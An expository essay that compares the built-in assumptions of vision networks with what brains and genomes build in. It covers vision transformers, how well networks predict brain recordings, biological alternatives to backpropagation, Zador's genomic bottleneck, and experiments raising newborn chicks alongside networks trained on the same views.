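In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested whether a network could do without most of this built-in knowledge. They took a transformer, which other researchers had designed for machine translation, and changed it as little as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each patch like a word in a sentence. Every layer can combine information from patches far apart, and at the start of training the network has no information about which patches are neighbours. Some assumptions remain, because each patch groups nearby pixels together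 and parts of the network apply the same weights to every patch.

They pretrained vision transformers on three collections of labelled photographs and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Pretraining images | Transformer with 86 million weights | Transformer with 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 |
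| 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 |

With 1.3 million images, the transformers did worse than convolutional networks, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. In a separate comparison on parts of the largest collection, one transformer was far behind a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computing after 9 million images, but ahead of it after 90 million. After pretraining on the full collection, the best transformer reached 88.6 percent, while the best convolutional network reached 87.5 percent and needed four times as much computing.

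The transformer learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. It represents each patch's position by a list of numbers, and after training these lists were more similar for patches that were close together or in the same row or column. In the early layers, some attention heads combined only nearby patches, much like a convolutional filter, while others combined patches from most of the image.

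The largest collection contains slightly fewer images than the number of glances a person makes in five years. People move their eyes about three times a second, so someone awake for 16 hours a day makes about 315 million glances in that time. But glances come without labels, and most show the same few places.

Bachmann and colleagues removed even the patches, so every unit in the first layer of their plain network received the whole image. They pretrained it on about 12 million images and tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on ImageNet. In some versions they mirrored, cropped and blended the training images. The plain networks received images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, while the convolutional network received them at their original sizes.

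| Network | Pretraining | Altered images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | no | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| Plain | no | yes | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Plain | yes | no | 69.9% | 15.2% |
| Plain | yes | yes | 91.5% | 38.7% |
| Deeper plain, average of 100 crops | yes | yes | 95.5% | 51.5% |
| Small convolutional | no | yes | 93.2% | 69.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a plain network with enough data caught up with a small convolutional network that had no pretraining, but on ImageNet it was still far behind. Averaging its predictions over 100 crops of each ImageNet image helped a lot, which suggests that it had trouble finding objects that were not in the middle of the image.

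Altering the images helped even more than pretraining. On both tests, the network did better with altered images and no pretraining than with pretraining on 12 million extra, unaltered images. Training a network on shifted crops of a photograph teaches it that a cat remains a cat when it moves, which convolution assumes. Bachmann and colleagues call this an indirect inductive bias, and they found that it made the network's first-layer weights more local. Data replaced much of the built-in assumption in this experiment, but people had put part of that assumption into the data by altering the images.

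The weak assumptions also changed the best way to divide computing power between more data and a larger network. With ten times as much computing power, a plain network does best with about 4.5 times as many images and 2.2 times as many weights. A language transformer does best with roughly three times as much data and three times as many weights.

Transformers have since become the usual choice for large image models. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) attributes this partly to collections of up to 5 billion images and partly to hardware that suits transformers. It adds that convolutional networks can adopt many of the same improvements, though this takes more computation. Convolution remains useful when data or computing power is limited. In the 2020 experiments, networks that began with convolutional layers and continued as a transformer slightly outperformed pure transformers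 among small models, but not among large ones.

### Untrained networks and brain recordings

Convolution could help with images because it suits photographs, or because it makes a network work somewhat like the visual cortex. To look for this similarity, researchers show the same images to a network and to people or monkeys. They predict the recorded brain activity from a weighted sum of the network's internal signals, as Botos and colleagues did with people playing unfamiliar games.

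In the best-known early result, from 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks to sort images into categories (*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, 2020). The final layers best predicted activity in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object recognition, while intermediate layers best predicted activity in V4, an earlier stage. Training and architecture could both have contributed to this match.

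In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University separated the effects of architecture and training by testing untrained networks. They compared convolutional, transformer and fully connected networks with random weights to visual responses from people and monkeys. The convolutional networks matched the brain recordings best when each stage reduced the size of the image and increased the number of features. These networks came close to classic pretrained ones, according to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. Adding features to the other two architectures helped much less.

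Only the networks were untrained. The researchers still fitted the weighted sum to brain recordings, and a very wide random network provides a great many features for that fit. Elmoznino and Bonner had themselves found in earlier work that networks whose signals vary in more independent ways predict brain activity better, whatever their other properties. But if extra features alone explained the result, they should have helped transformers and fully connected networks about as much. They didn't, which is good evidence that the convolutional layout contributes something. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary in the same journal, Wang and Ponce (2025) also conclude that structure alone can help explain why models match brains.

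Other studies have found a similar effect of architecture. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that match brain recordings. With random weights, the best ones matched the recordings better than pretrained image classifiers did. However, the search used brain data to choose the architectures, so even the untrained networks had in a sense learned from the brain.

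A network can also match the visual cortex without being able to recognise images. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks with human brain scans. An untrained convolutional network got 10 percent of images right, no better than chance, and training it with backpropagation raised this to 75 percent. But the untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, slightly better than the trained one. Both matches were very weak, with a correlation of 0.053 for the untrained network.

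Training matters more for later visual areas. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with brain scans of people looking at 62 objects. Trained networks accounted for 57 percent more of the explainable variation in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex than untrained ones.

Networks that learn from enough data do not need convolution to match the brain, either. In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), the early layers of trained transformers and convolutional networks matched electrical recordings from people about equally well, and the later layers of the transformers matched them better than those of the convolutional networks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* cites earlier findings that training data and task often affect the match more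 than architecture does. As with accuracy, convolution seems to matter most when a network has learned little or nothing.

### What a good prediction can show

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks we can learn little about how brains work from such comparisons. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though the two have entirely different mechanisms.

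They support this with an experiment in which researchers added a small patch of pixels to photographs so that its position revealed the type of object. A network trained on these photographs learned to use the patch instead of the object. The researchers then measured how similar the network's signals were for each pair of images, and compared these similarities with those in a monkey's IT cortex. For some placements of the patches, the network matched the monkey as well as a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did. Such a match is unlikely to happen by accident, because the placements had to mirror the similarities in the monkey's brain activity. But the experiment shows that a network can score highly without sharing any of the monkey's way of recognising objects.

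In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together. When an image combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people see a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant. An average score on ordinary photographs can hide this difference. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to test models with controlled experiments that change one property of an image at a time.

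They also question how reliable the scores are. When they wrote, Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, based its IT score on data from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top ten on one V1 test and outside the top 110 on another.

Yamins, James DiCarlo and others replied in *Let's move forward* (2023) that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without offering an alternative. They argue that a science of vision needs models that can take in actual images and a shared way to compare them. They plan to add new tests to Brain-Score. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos regard deep networks as the most promising models of human object recognition, though not yet adequate ones. Bowers and his co-authors answered that they had never called for abandoning neural networks, and that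 a model should explain vision rather than just predict data.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since a shared ranking can include controlled experiments. Some of the differences between networks and people have also shrunk. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that when an image's shape and texture indicated different objects, one of their models chose the shape 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people and 20 to 30 percent for most earlier networks. The model was a transformer, so it came closer to people's choices on this test without convolution.

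But the objection about mechanisms still stands. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) likewise argues that high scores may not be enough to show that a model resembles the brain, and warns that larger models may predict brain activity better while working less like a brain.

### Do brains use backpropagation?

Even if a trained network and a brain represented images the same way, they could have learned to do so differently. Backpropagation comes from calculus rather than biology, and it is hard to see how a brain could carry it out exactly.

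The two-unit network from the start of the report, which had weights of 0.5 and 1, shows one of the difficulties. To work out how the first weight should change, backpropagation multiplied the error signal by the second weight. A computer can look up that weight, but a chemical synapse passes signals in only one direction. A brain would need a separate backward connection of the same strength, which would have to change whenever the forward one did. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. As Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, the wiring of the cortex does not support such mirrored connections.

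However, an approximation may be good enough. Feedback alignment gives the backward connections random strengths and never changes them. Suppose the backward connection in the two-unit network has a strength of −0.5 instead of 1, and the units pass negative sums on unchanged. With the same step size as before, the first weight initially moves the wrong way, and after five steps the output has fallen from 1 to about −1.5. By then the first weight is negative, so the first unit sends a negative signal, and the next step makes the second weight negative too. The product of the two weights is now positive, and after seven steps the output is 3.06. The forward weights have adapted to feedback that was initially wrong.

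Another candidate is predictive coding, a theory in which each layer of the brain predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and cells signal the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can approximate backpropagation even if each connection changes based only on the activity of the cells it joins. These methods show that brains could learn in a similar way, but they have not always worked well on difficult tasks. Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and related methods on ImageNet in 2018 and found that these methods did much worse than backpropagation.

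Raugel and colleagues looked for signs of backpropagation in the human brain. They reasoned that if brains did something like it, error signals should appear after the ordinary visual signals and travel from late visual areas back to early ones. They took both kinds of signal from DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, and used them to predict brain recordings. Four people had viewed 22,500 images during magnetic recordings, which show when brain activity occurs. Eight others had each viewed 10,000 scenes in a scanner, which shows where brain activity occurs.

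As expected, ordinary signals from DINOv3's early layers best matched early visual areas and early moments, and those from its later layers best matched later ones. The gradients predicted brain activity too, and improved on the predictions from the ordinary signals. But gradients from all layers matched best at the same moment, which was no later than when the final layer's ordinary signals matched best. Gradients from the late layers tended to match early visual areas, the reverse of what backpropagation would predict. Both spatial trends were weak, with correlations of 0.35 for the ordinary signals and −0.27 for the gradients.

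This is evidence against the brain running backpropagation layer by layer, at least with an error like DINOv3's. It doesn't rule out every approximation of backpropagation, because recordings from outside the head can't show what happens at single synapses. By the clock argument, the gradients' success at predicting brain activity isn't evidence that brains compute them.

The units, which add up their inputs and apply a fixed function, are also much simpler than the cells that inspired them. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron. The networks needed five to eight layers to reproduce its behaviour to the millisecond. Much of the complexity came from one type of receptor on the neuron's branches, and without it, a single inner layer was enough.

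The biological origin of neural networks thus only partly supports the comparison with brains. Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats suggested a useful assumption about images, and engineers kept it because it raised accuracy when data were limited. Its success is evidence about photographs, in which nearby pixels are related and objects appear in different places. It is little evidence of how a cat or a person learns to see, because the rule that set the network's weights did not come from those experiments.

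## Newborn animals and what the genome builds in

Engineers borrowed one wiring pattern, convolution, from the visual cortex. Animals inherit far more wiring than that, and some can walk or hunt almost as soon as they are born. In *A critique of pure learning*, Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring shaped by evolution, and that animals need so few examples because of this wiring more than any clever way of learning.

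### Behaviour without practice

Zador notes that one system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers. Many AI researchers concluded that children must learn mainly from unlabelled experience. Zador replies that many animals would have too little time to learn this way, even with an excellent method. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

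Very fast learning might explain some of these cases, so fostering experiments are better evidence. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Young raised by a mother of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Natural selection should often favour innate behaviour. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. If the two are otherwise equal, the first will win, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning is useful when the right behaviour depends on local conditions. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the nearest ones are.

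Much behaviour is partly innate and partly learned. Some cells in a rat's brain become active only when the rat is in a particular place. Together, these cells act as a map of space, which forms the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to form the map is innate, but the map's content depends on where the rat goes.

These examples show that animals inherit some complex behaviour, but Zador lists cases without counting them, so the examples do not establish that most behaviour is innate. He also acknowledges that people may spend more time learning than any other animal.

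### How much fits in a genome

DNA uses four letters, so each letter can carry two bits of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which gives it a capacity of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

A complete list of the brain's connections, even without their strengths, would be much longer. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 100 trillion connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The list would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 460 terabytes, which is some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador rounds this up to a factor of at least a million.

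A genome has room to specify every connection in a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so one bit for each possible connection makes 302 × 302, or about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

For a large brain, the genome can only contain rules for wiring. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) also concludes that brain development follows orderly rules rather than a look-up table.

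Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful, because it may favour general rules over ones that suit a single situation. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given people a larger one. Even a genome that size would hold only about one part in 15,000 of the full list.

We can't infer from the calculation how much behaviour is innate, because a short rule can produce an elaborate behaviour but can also leave most of the behaviour to be learned. One of Zador's own examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. AlphaZero needed 21 million games to carry out something like it.

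### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a few rules could generate a network that works without further training. They used a small network as the "genome" and a large one as the "brain":

1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights. Its input is a pair of labels, one for each of two units, and its output is the weight of the connection between them.
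3. Use the small network to generate a new set of weights for the large one.
4. Return to step 1, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The labels are strings of zeros and ones. In the version for handwritten digits, each pixel's label has ten bits, five for its column and five for its row. The small network has far too few weights to memorise the large network's, so it has to use regularities, such as weights that change gradually from one pixel to the next. In practice, each layer of the large network had its own small network.

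The table shows how well the large network did with the generated weights, before any more training. Compression is the number of weights in the large network divided by the number in the small ones.

| Task | Compression | Correct with generated weights | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Ten kinds of photograph | 92 | 76% | 89% |
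| Ten kinds of photograph | 361 | 56% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10 percent right on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to that level, so both the arrangement of the weights and their typical size mattered. On the video game BeamRider, a network generated at about 3,500-fold compression played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one.

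These networks were ready at "birth" only because they inherited a compressed result of earlier training. For digits, that training ran for 500 cycles of 10,000 images each, or 5 million presentations in all, about four times as many as ordinary training from random weights uses.

Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether the compressed weights help a network learn a new task. Those for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing, but those for photographs helped with pictures of house numbers. Copying all the trained weights cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did equally well with 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower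 than starting from random weights.

Compression also helped a simulated cheetah. Ordinary training often produced odd ways of moving, such as sliding on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks generated at 4.9-fold compression made the cheetah run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, these networks adapted much faster than direct copies of the uncompressed ones.

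Zador argued in 2019 that inherited wiring lets animals learn very rapidly. The photograph experiment supports only part of this. The generated network started well ahead, but from there it improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy. This may be because the method rewards good performance before training. McCoy and Griffiths instead chose starting weights by how well their network performed after training, and the network then learned formal languages from far fewer examples.

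Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment has a large flaw as a model of evolution. It writes what the large network has learned back into the small one, whereas animals do not genetically pass on what they learn. It also uses gradient descent, while evolution relies on variation and selection. Its compression ratios, though impressive, are hundreds of times smaller than the brain's.

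### Searching for wiring instead of weights

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) gave every connection in a network the same weight, rather than training each weight individually, and searched for wiring that would work whatever the shared weight was.

The search began with very simple networks. It tested each one six times, each time giving all the connections the same weight, between −2 and 2. It ranked the networks by average score and usually also by size. It then made new networks from the best ones by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing what a unit computes. The table compares the best networks it found with ordinary networks on three simulated tasks. Higher scores are better.

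| Task | Found wiring, random shared weight | Found wiring, best shared weight | Found wiring, all weights trained | Ordinary network, random shared weight | Ordinary network, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 515 | 723 | 932 | 7 | 918 |
| Walk on two legs | 51 | 261 | 332 | −107 | 347 |
| Drive a racing car | 375 | 608 | 893 | −85 | 906 |

With the best shared weight, the networks found by the search scored between two thirds and four fifths as high as an ordinary trained network. They balanced the pole after a few swings and drove the car competently, though they cut corners. The same approach recognised about 92 percent of handwritten digits, roughly as many as a trained single-layer network.

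The wiring worked by relating inputs to one another. In the pole task, units that reverse the sign of the cart's position push the cart left when it is too far right, and right when it is too far left. The size of the push can vary a good deal as long as its direction is correct. When Gaier and Ha gave each connection its own random weight, the pole score fell from 515 to 57, and the other two scores became negative.

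This experiment shows that an architecture can contain much of the solution to a task, but finding that architecture still took trial and error. The walking search ran for 2,048 generations of 480 networks, or nearly a million candidates, and the digit search covered almost four million. The car also relied on a separate pretrained network that reduced each picture of the track to 16 numbers.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

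Newly hatched chicks can walk, so researchers can test them before they have had months of uncontrolled experience. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to a moving object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it.

In 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone in a white chamber. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a shape on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed this object from the old angle and 11 new ones, each time beside an unfamiliar object. The chicks usually stayed near their own object at every angle, even when the unfamiliar one looked more like the view they had already seen. Wood concluded that newborn brains contain machinery for recognising objects from any angle.

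Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, trained artificial networks on views like those the chicks saw. They built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a camera through it at a chick's height and used the pictures for training, without labels. One training method made a network's internal signals similar for pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of each other and different for other pictures. Successive views of the turning object are close in time, so the network comes to represent them alike.

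The table gives the percentage of correct choices between the two objects, where chance is 50 percent. The smallest network used the time-based method, and the other two learned from altered copies of single images.

| Convolutional network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other. The deepest network did well before training and improved little with it, while the others started lower and improved much more. Full backpropagation is not necessary for this task, since networks also reached the chicks' level when each block of layers learned from its own error, with no error signal passing back between blocks.

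Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, withdrew his earlier conclusion. They now think newborn brains contain general machinery for learning from things that happen close together in time, and that this machinery is enough to explain the chicks' success. They also compare such learning to evolution and call both blind. That is misleading for their networks, because most of them used ordinary gradient descent, which is not blind.

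### Do transformers need more data than chicks?

Convolution might have given these networks an unfair advantage, so Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, repeated the test with transformers. Those trained on 80,000 images from the virtual chamber matched or outperformed the chicks. The researchers concluded that transformers are no more data-hungry than newborn brains. Convolutional networks with the same training objective beat the transformers by 7.3 percent, which suggests that built-in assumptions about images still helped.

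The conclusion depends on how one counts a chick's data. If a chick takes in a new image every tenth of a second and sleeps half the time, it sees about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. By this count, 80,000 pictures amount to about four hours of life. But the transformers went through their pictures 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, which is more than the chick gets in its first week.

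The networks also had help in the test. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its signals, using labelled pictures of both objects. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. In a version without labels, the convolutional network and three of the four transformers still responded differently to the two objects, but this version produced no percentage to compare with the chicks' choices.

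Telling two objects apart is also much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, a task transformers did badly on when trained with 1.3 million images. The chick experiments show that transformers can learn one basic skill from a newborn's surroundings, but not that they generally learn as efficiently as animals.

Another experiment is a stricter test because it also compares failures. In *Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains*, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that chicks raised with line drawings did not learn to recognise objects. Transformers trained with the time-based method failed in the same way, but convolutional networks succeeded. On this task, the transformers, which have less built-in knowledge of images, behaved more like the chicks than the convolutional networks did.

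### Chicks that ignore the evidence

The same laboratory has also found the best evidence against a purely general learner. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) first describes eight chicks raised with a single object that never passed behind anything. When the object later moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near that screen than near the other.

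They then raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. Each chick saw thousands of these events and no normal ones. In the tests, all four still went to the screen where the object had disappeared, just like four chicks raised in a normal world. The false rule was as reliable in its world as the true rule was in the normal one, so a network that started from random weights and learned only which events follow which should have been able to learn either.

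Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence, the expectation that hidden objects continue to exist, is an inductive bias, and they suggest that it develops in the egg. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, as objects do, so the waves could act as training data that the body makes for itself. A genome needs little space to specify such waves and a general learning rule, so this is one way the bias could be inherited despite the genome's limited capacity.

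Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a different explanation in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* (2024). A fixed circuit in the brainstem could track where something important was last seen and direct the animal there, so the chicks may not have learned anything about hidden objects, in the egg or afterwards. The circuit would have evolved in a world where objects don't teleport, and contrary experience would not change it. Byrnes calls this a hunch, and the experiment cannot rule it out because it recorded only where the chicks stood, not what they expected to find there.

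Experience does matter in other ways, as chicks that see an object jump visibly from place to place develop poorer object permanence. Other studies have found more abilities that chicks have before the relevant experience. According to The Conversation's *How newborn chicks are helping to settle a centuries old debate*, chicks that had felt smooth or bumpy objects but never seen them could match them to what they saw, and chicks with no visual experience expected objects to move in line with gravity. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2026), in *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics*, report that newly hatched chicks have both innate and learned preferences for certain visual patterns.

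### Is pretraining a stand-in for evolution?

Comparisons between people and machines, including Patel's word counts, usually start at birth. Zador thinks this leaves out most of the data behind an animal's abilities.

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that searches over genomes, scored by number of offspring, and learning as an inner loop that adjusts one brain during one life. Training a network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning.

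Including evolution reverses the usual comparison between the data animals and models learn from. Zador refers to "countless quadrillions" of animals. If just one quadrillion had each lived for one day and seen 430,000 images, they would have seen about 4 × 10²⁰ images in total, four million times the 100 trillion tokens at the upper end of Patel's estimates for leading models.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar case in an October 2025 interview with Patel. A zebra can run after its mother soon after birth, he said, because evolution has built that ability in. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet text, which he called "crappy evolution". This training gives a model a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

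Patel objected that evolution gives us a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Zador had pointed out the same difference in 2019. Pretraining usually passes on all or most of the weights, while an animal receives only what fits in the genome. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome. Karpathy partly agreed with Patel. He thinks pretraining both stores facts and develops a general ability to learn from context, and he would like to remove many of the facts and keep the ability.

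A model with 1.5 billion four-bit weights would fit into 750 megabytes, roughly the size of the human genome, so file size alone does not refute the analogy between evolution and pretraining. But pretraining sets each weight directly, while the genome contains rules for building a brain with 100 trillion connections, and much of the detail has to come from development and experience. Evolution also cannot have stored facts about Python or the French Revolution, which a model learns in pretraining.

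Sutton denies that text gives a model a suitable prior. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a prior has to be about something real, and that predicting text provides no standard for what is true. His plan to copy knowledge from robot to robot would pass on everything the first robot had learned, whereas no animal can pass on all it has learned.

The disagreement matters most for whether animals have a better way of learning than machines. Zador takes the strongest position in slides for a talk: "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." On this view, animals need less experience because they start with better wiring. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel nearly the opposite in November 2025. He accepts that evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent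 for evolution to have shaped us for them, so he thinks people may have a better learning method.

The chick experiments fit Zador's view for one visual skill, because ordinary networks learned it from similar pictures. Sutskever's examples are harder to explain on that view, but they do not isolate the learning method either, because anyone who learns to program has already had years of language, schooling and practice at solving problems.

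Comparing an adult with a pretrained model is the right way to measure how much experience a new task requires. But finding out which learning method is better would require giving an animal and a network the same starting assumptions and the same experience. The chick studies come closest to matching the experience, but no one knows how to match the assumptions, because no one can yet read them from a genome.
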